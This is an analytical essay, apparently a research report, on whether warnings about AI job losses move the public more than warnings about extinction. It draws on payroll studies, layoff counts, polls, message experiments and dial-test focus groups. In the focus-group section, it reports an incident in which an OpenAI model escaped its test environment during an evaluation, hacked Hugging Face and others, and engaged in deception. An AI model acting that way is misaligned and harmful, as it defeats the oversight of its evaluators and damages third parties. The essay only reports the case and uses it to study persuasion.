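The best evidence that AI is displacing people concerns those who are just starting work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 to compare occupations by exposure, meaning roughly how much of the work AI can do. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers was 16% in an earlier version of the paper, and it has widened steadily since the first version in August 2025.

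This doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 130, employment in the exposed ones could have grown from 100 to 105 and still be 19% behind. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no evidence of widespread displacement across the economy.

On the policy podcast ChinaTalk, Leicht offered a reason why the damage would fall on beginners. Junior staff do much of the repetitive work that AI agents are good at, and firms hire them partly because they will need experienced staff later. A firm can save money immediately by skipping a year of junior hiring. If every firm does this, few people will have five to eight years' experience when firms need them to supervise the agents.

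Other causes could produce a similar gap. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cautions that employment in exposed occupations may partly reflect shocks to the whole economy. When borrowing is expensive, for example, a software company may stop recruiting graduates long before it dismisses its senior engineers. The timing also raises doubts about AI as the cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the decline began before ChatGPT's release, and Hall points out that unemployment among recent graduates overtook the rate for all workers in late 2018, four years before the release. He thinks the surge in people earning degrees after 2010 is a likelier explanation than AI. But more graduates competing for each job wouldn't explain why exposed occupations would employ fewer young people relative to other occupations.

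Studies of unemployment mostly don't find the gap. Chandar used the government's monthly household survey instead of payroll records and found no systematic difference between occupations more and less exposed to AI in 2025. McCrory found that unemployment had not worsened, relative to other workers, for those whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Anthropic's model Claude to automate.

These results can fit with the payroll study. Unemployment statistics by occupation are usually based on people's last jobs, so a graduate who can't find an accounting job doesn't count as an unemployed accountant. If AI mostly keeps newcomers out, much of its effect won't appear in these statistics. McCrory himself notes that hiring of young people has softened in highly exposed roles.

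The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and total employment. It also cites a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly of juniors. The report describes early losses among freelancers as well. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writers on one online platform were earning 5.2% less a month, though demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

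AI is a plausible cause of part of the 19% gap, and the gap's widening is what one would expect as AI improves. Nobody has shown how much of the gap is due to AI.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November 2026, according to a Chinese report on the firm's figures, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That is 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. In November alone, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, 28% of the month's total. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer-products makers and insurers now cite AI, as technology companies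 do.

The figures are small for an economy this size. In November alone, the labour force shrank by more than the number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI in eleven months. The Senate staff's estimate would require an average of 9.7 million lost jobs a year. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) found that announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41% to 692,510, although more than half of that fall came from government, which had cut jobs heavily in 2025.

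The AI count also varies widely from month to month. It had reached 112,713 by the end of July, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), which leaves fewer than 9,000 for August, September and October combined. November's figure was more than 16 times October's. AI's ability to do office work didn't fall and rise with these figures, so the count must depend heavily on when a few large companies announce cuts.

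Challenger's count also depends on what employers choose to announce. The firm records the employer's stated reason for a cut without independently verifying it. Leicht told ChinaTalk that companies already blame AI for layoffs that have little to do with it because it makes "a convenient story". An executive may well prefer to tell investors about automation rather than falling sales. Some of the announced cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

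The count can also be too low, because a company that leaves vacancies unfilled has no layoffs to announce. In 2025 Axios described chief executives pausing job listings while they worked out whether AI could do the work. It also disclosed that its own managers had to explain why AI wouldn't be doing a job before they could fill it. Campaigners can't get the number of jobs AI has taken, or even a minimum, from these announcements.

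### Productivity and labour's share of income

If companies were replacing workers with AI on a large scale, productivity, or output per hour of work, should be rising unusually fast. Ordinary growth would be good evidence against mass displacement but weak evidence against smaller losses, since a firm may spend months learning to use AI before it produces more, and losing some junior jobs would barely change the national average. A jump in productivity wouldn't be strong evidence of AI job loss on its own, because productivity can also rise when firms buy better equipment of any kind or close their least efficient sites in a slump.

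Labour's share of income can sound more alarming. Employee pay and benefits make up around half of US gross domestic income, a smaller share than in 1970.

Campaigners could easily misuse this figure. The share falls whenever profits grow faster than pay, even if nobody loses a job. A boom in AI chip sales could lower it before the chips replace any workers. The Senate staff trace the gap between American productivity and wages back to 1973, so AI can't have caused most of it. The share can also hold steady while AI displaces people, for instance if a law firm stops hiring juniors and pays its remaining lawyers more.

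### What a campaigner can say

Campaigners can accurately say that young people in the occupations most exposed to AI have fallen behind their peers in other work, and that employers blame AI for many more layoffs than they did a year ago. Both claims are true even if AI explains only part of the gap and some employers are using it as an excuse.

Amodei's claim that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and bring 10–20% unemployment by 2030 is only a forecast. A citation should include his name and the date, and preferably mention that McCrory doesn't expect this within a year. The 97 million figure needs even more explanation because it adds up a language model's assessments of tasks.

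AI has not caused mass unemployment so far. Unemployment is 4%, and the researchers who found the gap for young workers looked for economy-wide displacement and didn't find it.

These distinctions will matter most if mass unemployment comes later than forecast. Anyone who has adopted Amodei's dates will face a new jobs report every month until May 2030, and opponents will quote each good one. A campaigner who attributed the forecast to him, and said that displacement might start with reduced hiring and take much longer to spread, would have less to retract. Listeners may still miss these distinctions and remember only that people who worry about AI said the jobs would be gone by now.

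If mass unemployment arrives, the public will listen to those who warned of it, perhaps long before unemployment reaches 10%. Leicht thinks the loss of 20,000 jobs in one place could become a national story, especially if the workers are young graduates, because many voters have children who hope for the same careers. Hall cites research suggesting that people judge the economy by how others like themselves are doing, so the warnings could convince many who still have jobs. Campaigners would have to share the credit with Amodei, who is building the technology, and argue with economists over whether AI or a recession caused the losses. They would have been right only about jobs, though listeners might reasonably trust them more on other subjects.

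## Do warnings about jobs move people more than warnings about extinction?

When people have to choose between warnings about AI, they tend to say job loss would do more than extinction to make them act. It's less clear that either warning makes them act. In an experiment with more than 11,000 people, those who read a warning about jobs supported government intervention more than those who read nothing, but they weren't measurably more willing to sign a petition.

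### Worry when a pollster asks

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. More were concerned that AI would replace human relationships (60%) than that it would lead to mass unemployment (57%), according to the foundation's report *On the Razor's Edge* (2025).

Most Americans also say they worry about extinction when pollsters ask about it. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). This doesn't show that extinction worries people more than job loss does, because the two polls were 15 months apart and asked different people different questions.

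Comparing the same people's answers about both risks is a better guide. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and Futurism reported that 67% expected consequences beyond our control. "Beyond our control" covers many outcomes milder than extinction. Still, these two figures give a campaigner little reason to prefer warnings about jobs.

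The percentages also depend on which answers a pollster adds together. For *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, Verasight asked 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025 how concerned they were about that loss. About 31% were extremely concerned, 27% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Verasight's headline figure of 85% includes all three groups. Without the "somewhat" group, it would have been 58%.

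This may explain why sources conflict over whether fear of losing control of AI has collapsed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has held steady, with around 60% of people concerned in various polls. Two of the paper's four authors work at Seismic, yet another figure attributed to Seismic shows a fall from 67% to 36% in two years.

The 60% figure is safer to use. It comes from Seismic's own staff, and Seismic's press release on the survey doesn't mention a fall. The fieldwork took place in a single month, so a two-year trend would have to compare it with an earlier poll, such as the British government's 2023 survey, which the paper also cites. One guess is that the 36% came from comparing a poll that counted people who were somewhat concerned with one that didn't, which could make worry appear to drop steeply even if nobody changed their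 mind. A real drop that steep would also be hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's 73% a year later.

### What people worry about unprompted

People can worry about AI without ranking it among society's biggest problems. When Seismic asked people in the five countries to rank society's problems without steering them towards AI, they placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

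The best argument for the job-loss frame is that unemployment already ranks above AI on that list, so a campaigner who connects the two doesn't have to persuade anyone to care about a new subject. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one of several forces that make life more pressured and less secure, rather than as a problem in itself.

A later Swedish survey, published by the think tank Futurion (2026) with Seismic, found the same pattern. Swedes ranked war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as the biggest problems. They expected AI to make both worse, but were most pessimistic about its effects on disinformation and unemployment.

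Even job loss is on fewer people's minds than polls suggest. The Tony Blair Institute reports that 70% of Americans fear AI will cost jobs, but that only a little over a quarter of British workers have AI's effects on the labour market at the front of their minds. Because these figures come from different countries, the gap between them is only a rough sign of how many people agree with the worry but don't often think about it.

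Much of the worry is also about other people's jobs. In a 2025 Pew survey of more than 5,200 American workers, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 32% thought AI would mean fewer opportunities for themselves in the long run. That is less than half the share who feared for workers in general in the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

Trippenbach and colleagues used Google searches to measure interest in extinction. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk signed by leading researchers and executives. Those searches hardly changed during the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news spread of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that search data is volatile and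 doesn't necessarily predict lasting mobilisation. It's also an odd test of fear, because someone can be frightened by an interview with Hinton and never search for "AI extinction".

An extinction warning by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, reached a large audience in September 2026. Fortune (2026) counted it as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023. This time Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed the warning and put the odds of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared this to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Axios also reported that people outside the laboratories increasingly heard such warnings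 as a safety alarm.

Catastrophic AI risk can therefore get attention without being tied to jobs. But Coxon addressed his main appeal to fellow AI researchers and didn't tell other readers what to do, according to another article in Fortune (2026). Other people on social media suggested calling legislators.

### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why direct appeals fail. The first comes from terror management theory, according to which people reminded of death defend themselves by avoiding or dismissing the reminder and holding more tightly to what they already believe. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might catch someone's eye and then trigger this defence.

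The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows if it keeps doubling. A quantity that doubles every three months is about 4,000 times larger after three years, and hardly anyone would guess a number close to that. A scenario in which AI systems improve themselves at a similar rate therefore feels like fiction, even to someone who can follow each step.

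The third is the self-reference effect, in which people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Most adults have lost a job or know someone who has, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and the examples that come to mind come from films.

The researchers acknowledge that they took these mechanisms from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that the mechanisms apply to AI. Their own example of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, also complicates the account, because it affected public opinion even though it showed death on a vast scale. They explain that viewers could draw on Hiroshima and the Second World War. If they're right, the obstacle for AI campaigners may be that the threat is unfamiliar, more than that it involves death. Warnings about a catastrophe people can picture, such as an engineered pandemic, might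 then move them more than warnings about one caused by a superintelligence.

### Choosing among 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues compared the topics directly in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

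This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Fifteen questions with four messages each make 60 showings per person. Spread over 18 messages, that means each person saw each message about 3.3 times, and the whole sample saw it about 3,540 times. In its simplest form, a message's score is

(times chosen as most likely − times chosen as least likely) ÷ times shown.

Suppose people picked a message as the most likely to move them on 1,300 of its 3,540 showings, and as the least likely on 500. Its score would be (1,300 − 500) ÷ 3,540, or about +0.23. A message with the counts reversed would score about −0.23. If everyone answered at random, each message would be picked as most likely about as often as least likely, a quarter of the time each, and would score about zero.

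Asking people to choose between messages has an advantage over asking them to rate each one, since many would call every warning about AI "very important". Messages about jobs ranked first on average. Messages about children ranked second, and their scores varied the least. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

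The result is good evidence about which of these messages Americans prefer, but it can't show whether any of them works. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores balance around zero whether all 18 messages are effective or none are.

A control group of people who read no message would show whether each message works. Suppose 5 people in 100 would sign a petition without reading anything. If 20 would sign after reading about jobs and 12 after reading about extinction, both messages work. If 5 would sign after the jobs message and 2 after the extinction message, the first does nothing and the second puts people off. The jobs message would rank higher in both cases. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly when the behaviour takes effort.

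An average can also hide a committed minority. If one person in ten always chose the extinction messages and everyone else rejected them, the theme would rank near the bottom. It might still recruit more activists than a theme most people mildly liked, because petitions and protests attract only a small part of the public.

Each theme had three messages, so one weak message could also lower a theme's average a lot. A mental-health message in which someone describes AI as a good therapist that made them doubt reality did so poorly that, without it, the theme would have averaged about zero. Seismic already favoured talking about everyday harms, and its staff helped write all the messages, including those about extinction. A group like ControlAI might have written better extinction messages.

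Warnings about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, behind those about jobs and children, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This matters for safety campaigners because an AI-assisted biological attack is also a catastrophic risk. Respondents rejected warnings about extinction but were fairly receptive to warnings about a catastrophe involving a recognisable weapon.

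### Jobs behind data centres

Social Change Lab, which studies protest, planned to go further and measure whether people would act. In its funding pitch on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, it described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who are concerned about AI and the few who do anything. It planned to divide people among eight conditions covering harms such as job losses, warfare, surveillance and extinction, then record what they intended to do and whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

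The resulting trial, published in March 2026, involved 3,467 British adults. Social Change Lab randomised what they read and registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

This ranking agrees with the American one where they overlap, with jobs above extinction in both, although the two come from different countries and used different methods. The scores don't measure the share of people who would act, so 58 for jobs and 14 for extinction doesn't mean that a jobs campaign would attract four times as many volunteers.

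But jobs ranked far below the top. If the aim is mobilisation alone, the trial supports leading with data centres and their use of water and electricity. In an online experiment, the economist Brodeur and colleagues found that negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulating it, and that it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. Support for regulation is a weaker outcome than action, but both results favour environmental messages. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez may therefore have chosen well in targeting data centres with their bill.

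More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. That figure covers everyone who took part, so it doesn't by itself show which harm made them sign. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but this is a correlation, and some people may have been both angrier and more willing to sign before they read anything. Participants were also more likely to act over harms that are happening now and that affect people they feel responsible for.

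A data centre under construction fits that description better than a forecast of 20% unemployment by 2030, and so does a layoff if the campaigner can name the employer.

### A speech about jobs and a petition

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a jobs message on its own. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. A control group of 3,304 read no speech. The others each read a short speech by an imaginary politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation.

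The pessimistic speech closely resembles what populist campaigners say. The politician warns that occupations will disappear, wages will fall and the benefits will go to "tech tycoons", then promises to protect workers. The experiment had no extinction speech, so it shows how much a jobs warning achieves compared with saying nothing, but not whether it works better than an extinction warning.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic speech raised this by 6.7 percentage points and made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their views. Their choice of policies changed less clearly. All three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulating or breaking up big technology companies, so pessimism about jobs can't have been the reason for that increase.

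The researchers had also put three petitions on Change.org, one to match each speech, and they next asked respondents whether they would sign one. About 43% said they would. These people received a link to their chosen petition at the end of the survey, and 320 of them signed it. That was about 3% of the whole sample, or roughly one in 15 of those who had said they would sign.

Battiston and colleagues write in their abstract that politicising AI "reduces engagement in political mobilization", but this is true of only two of the three speeches. The optimistic speech made people 3 points less willing to sign any petition, and the balanced speech made them 3.5 points less willing. The pessimistic speech, the only one a campaigner would want to give, had no significant effect. The estimate was an increase of 0.8 points, with a margin of error from a decrease of nearly 2 points to an increase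 of about 3.

The abstract therefore doesn't justify concluding that warnings about jobs make people less likely to act. The figures do rule out a large gain, but only in what people said they would do. The researchers couldn't match the signatures on Change.org to the speeches people had read, so they can't tell whether the pessimistic speech produced any extra signatures.

Few people signed a petition, but most of those who did chose one that wasn't purely defensive. Of the signers, 52% chose the balanced petition, which called for promoting AI as well as protecting workers from it. Another 36% chose the pessimistic petition, and 12% chose the optimistic one.

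The pessimistic speech had a stronger effect on some groups, raising willingness to sign by 6.7 points among people over 65 and by about 5 points among people who were not in work, education or training. The researchers examined a dozen such groups, so one or two of these differences could be chance, and these two groups overlap because many people over 65 have retired. But Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Americans over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children. Warnings about work may most affect people who have little work of their own to lose, perhaps because they're thinking of their children and grandchildren.

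The effect on opinion faded. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 respondents again around two months later, those who had read different speeches no longer differed in their support for intervention. Major events had happened in between, including Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government. The original conditions had also been unusually favourable, because respondents had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue.

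The fieldwork predates the layoffs and protests of 2025 and 2026, which could make a jobs warning either more persuasive now or less necessary. The same caution applies to an earlier experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In a March 2024 survey, they gave Americans different forecasts of how soon highly capable AI would arrive. Nearer dates barely changed support for measures such as retraining or a basic income. Few respondents at the time would have known anyone whose employer blamed AI for a layoff, so the result may not hold now.

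### Why worry about jobs often stops short of action

These results conflict less once they are sorted by what the researchers measured.

| Outcome | Source | Warnings about jobs | Warnings about extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference among messages | Trippenbach and colleagues | First of six themes | Last of six |
| Willingness to act, on an index | Social Change Lab | 58 | 14 |
| Support for government intervention | Battiston and colleagues | Up 6.7 points | Not tested |
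| Willingness to sign a petition | Battiston and colleagues | No significant change | Not tested |
| Support for intervention about two months later | Battiston and colleagues | No lasting effect found | Not tested |

Warnings about jobs do well when the outcome is an opinion or a preference, and less well as the outcome gets closer to action. Seismic's focus groups suggest a reason. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own employment with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or make themselves harder to replace, so a warning about jobs may lead people to take a course rather than sign a petition.

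People also respond privately to AI in other ways. In a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults, King's College London found that 42% deliberately limit how much AI they use, mostly because of concerns about privacy and security. These people have already acted on their concern, but in a way that politicians won't notice.

People worried about job loss can retrain instead of campaigning, but nobody can retrain for extinction. The problem with extinction is that one person can do so little about it that any action may seem pointless. A local data centre makes a better campaign issue in this respect, because neighbours can't solve the problem individually but might be able to stop the project together.

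If so, warnings about job losses among workers in general should mobilise more people than warnings about the listener's own job. Battiston and colleagues tend towards this view. The speeches in their study changed people's views on policy without making them think they were more likely to lose their own jobs, which suggests that people were responding to what AI would do to society. This would also fit the strong response among people over 65.

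Other researchers have found that people also respond to a personal threat. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. A demonstration is more vivid than a speech, and people who have watched software do their work may find it harder to believe that retraining will solve the problem. But the experiment measured support for policies, so it doesn't show whether the videos would lead people to act.

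The job-loss frame has a poor record at winning votes. Sophie Borwein and colleagues, also cited by Battiston and colleagues, found that promises to protect workers win candidates less support when the threat is automation than when it is offshoring. Voters can blame a country and a company when a factory moves to Mexico, but automation can look like nobody's decision. Sanders and Bannon may be dealing with this when they talk about oligarchs and "broligarchs", since naming a billionaire presents a technological trend as someone's choice.

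Some people who fear for their jobs are already politically active. Seismic's survey identified a group called Tech-Positive Urbanites, about 20 million people across the five countries, mostly in mid-level office jobs and often in technical roles. They protest more than the average citizen, and they're twice as likely to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. Seismic considers them among the easiest people to mobilise. But they're also keen users of AI, and more willing than most to let it manage their money, so while they might well march for protection at work, it's harder to imagine them marching to stop the technology.

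The wording may matter as much as the topic. *UK Compass*, a study based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, found that 74% expected AI to mean fewer jobs. The study also tested five policy messages, and the most effective one named who was responsible, what would happen and what should be done. Job loss suits this kind of message because a campaigner can name a company, a number of layoffs and a bill. Coxon's warning about extinction included a consequence but no remedy that the public could demand. Adding one would allow a fairer comparison with the jobs messages than the extinction lines that people have rejected in surveys so far.

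## Does worry about jobs turn into worry about catastrophe?

Nobody has shown that worry about jobs turns into worry about catastrophe. When survey respondents prefer warnings about jobs to warnings about extinction, a campaigner learns to start with jobs, but the strategy depends on how people respond when the campaigner moves on to extinction.

Suppose a bookkeeper who lost her job to software stops to talk to a canvasser. Attention carries over if she keeps listening when the canvasser moves on to AI that escapes human control. Belief carries over if she comes to find that kind of catastrophe more plausible. Policy support carries over if she backs a rule meant to prevent it, such as licensing. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, she might listen politely and believe none of it, or sign a petition for licensing only because she wants to hurt the company that sold her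 employer the software.

Sherman's "side roads" to extinction work only if people who worry about jobs also come to believe in catastrophic risk. PauseAI US takes anyone who accepts its demands, so support for its policies is enough. Policy support would also be enough for Trippenbach and colleagues, who argue that campaigns about everyday worries will create "policy demand" for measures against AI's risks. However, their survey ranked messages without testing whether the top-ranked ones increased support for those measures. Social Change Lab's plan on Manifund likewise aimed to find messages that make people more willing to act, whether or not they come to believe in catastrophic risk.

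A technology founder bets in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on LessWrong, that people who start with a more immediate worry about AI can come to worry about catastrophe: "an engaged public is a teachable one." The example is a parent who is worried at first about a child's AI companion, learns why nobody can make such systems reliably safe, and then sees what that means for other uses of AI. This route is plausible because makers can't fully control either an AI companion or a superintelligence. Job loss is a harder place to start, because software that replaces a bookkeeper is doing what its buyer wanted. The bookkeeper learns that AI is capable, but not that it's hard to control.

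There is little evidence about attention beyond anecdote. A canvasser wrote in *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* that voters had become willing to discuss existential risk within about six months, and that other volunteers who cared about AI safety were having similar conversations. If that's right, campaigners may not need to open with jobs. But a voter who agrees that companies could lose control of AI may be thinking of scams and faulty chatbots.

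### Two rounds of focus groups

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the closest thing to a full test of whether worry about jobs turns into worry about catastrophe. It covers two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to a script, so researchers can see how they react to each line.

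Engagious expected the bridge to work. The firm planned to begin with AI problems that people already worried about, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophe, and then turn to regulation. The script it ended up recommending has four steps:

1. Current problems, namely jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. An emerging problem, the Hugging Face incident.
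3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause catastrophic harm or to gain control over others, or AI threatens humans all by itself.
4. Government action. The Department of Energy would test AI systems, laboratories would have to report worrying incidents, and companies would need a "kill switch". The script also calls for tighter export controls on chips, for states to be free to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and for citizens to have more say over data centres.

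The first-round script left out the second step. It instead cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Engagious then replaced the three executives with a simple account of how an OpenAI model had left its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they no longer saw the future problems as scaremongering. They began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry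 that films like these make an AI takeover seem unserious, but in these groups, hearing about a real case seems to have helped people use them to understand the danger.

Opening with jobs and other current problems wasn't enough to convince conservatives in July that an AI catastrophe was plausible.

Worry about catastrophe also mattered less for policy support than the plan assumed. Participants in the first round supported all six government measures whether or not they had that worry. A campaigner who wants only their support for such measures could skip the hardest step, persuading them to worry about catastrophe. Wording made more difference, at least to conservatives, who accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that the rules would work, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men feared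 that China wouldn't restrain itself if the United States did, though most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

Support for such rules was high before anyone had heard of the incident. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely American voters surveyed on 10 and 11 June wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 78% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. When the only options were an outright ban or no regulation, 63% chose the ban. Because support is already this high, a jobs message can't add much to the share of people who support these rules. It might make supporters care more about them, but neither the survey nor the focus groups measured that.

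### How far to trust the focus groups

Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the July or August script, so the August participants may have been easier to persuade. It also didn't report the group sizes. People in a focus group hear one another, so one horrified participant can influence the others.

The firm also changed several things at once. It replaced the executives with the incident. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users didn't think it applied to them, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. The new script also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. That admission alone might have disarmed some sceptics, and it probably prompted some of the talk about films. I would still guess that the incident made most of the difference, given how participants reacted to it.

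Every script opened with current problems, so the tests can't show what would have happened without them. People may have trusted the story about Hugging Face more because the speaker had begun with things they recognised. Jobs were only one of the five problems, and the results don't separate their effect from that of the others, such as children or data centres.

Engagious doesn't say who commissioned the work. The firm regularly does political research, including monthly focus groups with voters who switched from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, according to Sago's *Swing Voters Project, August 2025* (2025). In the AI tests, it was trying to build a persuasive case for safety rules, and it describes where "the messaging fell short". It also tested an optimistic script about AI, which participants found weak, but a firm looking for a persuasive safety message isn't a neutral judge of the other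 side's best arguments. In its favour, it reported that its first plan had failed with half its audience.

### Why an incident might persuade

People's reasons for dismissing extinction help explain the result. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons given by the 31% who disagreed: 36% said other problems were more important, 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, 22% thought it wasn't a threat yet, and 9% thought it would stay under human control.

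A layoff doesn't answer that last objection, because the software that replaced the bookkeeper did what it was programmed to do. A model that leaves its test environment and attacks another company answers it directly, and is also a fair answer to "not yet". It is a weaker answer to the other two groups. The attack on Hugging Face killed no one, and someone who ranks climate change above AI can still do so. A message about jobs might even strengthen that objection by giving people a more urgent AI problem to put ahead of extinction.

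The incident was also a story, and some stories persuade better than others. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those with an identifiable victim raised it more than those with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This could help the job-loss frame, since a story about one named bookkeeper should alarm people more than a forecast of 20% unemployment. However, the experiment did not test whether worry about one AI risk turns into worry about another.

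National polls can't show how much the incident persuaded the public. Worries about losing control of AI "burst into the national conversation" after the hack, according to Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026). But industry figures had issued new warnings by the time of the September poll in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), so either the hack or the warnings could have caused a rise in worry. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the source of the 73% who were concerned about human survival, also found that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Many listeners may therefore find it easier to believe in a catastrophe that someone causes deliberately.

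### From extinction to jobs

The best experiments on how one AI worry affects another are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They tested the common complaint that talk of doomsday draws attention away from problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The three experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about either existential risk, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

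The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In the first experiment it rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple hypotheses, and the third experiment didn't reproduce it.

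*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this study to argue that fears about AI generally reinforce one another. That seems a fair conclusion about how talk of extinction affects individual readers, but a legislature may have time for only one AI bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments don't show what happens to regulators' attention or to funding.

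Campaigners who use job loss to raise concern about extinction need an effect in the opposite direction, which they can't infer from this result. People who accept that AI could outwit humanity will readily accept that it could do an accountant's job, but they can accept the second without the first. Hoes and Gilardi also found that answers about existential risks and answers about immediate risks formed two separate clusters, which suggests that people don't see extinction as just a more severe version of the same worry.

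One group in the study read only headlines about immediate risks, so its responses bear on this question. The article plots that group's ratings of existential risk but discusses only the complaint about distraction. The data are public, so someone could quickly check whether those headlines made extinction seem more likely. A rise would give some support to the idea that worry about jobs can turn into worry about catastrophe, though the headlines covered a mixture of immediate harms, not job loss alone.

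### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether worry about jobs turns into worry about catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard of the audience before and after a book talk about existential risk on 11 March, to see how their views of the danger changed. A survey like this can help show whether a direct appeal changes minds, but not whether opening with jobs would help. People who choose to attend such a talk also may not be typical of the public.

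A proper test would assign people at random to four groups, each of which reads two passages of equal length:

| Group | First passage | Second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Neutral | Neutral |
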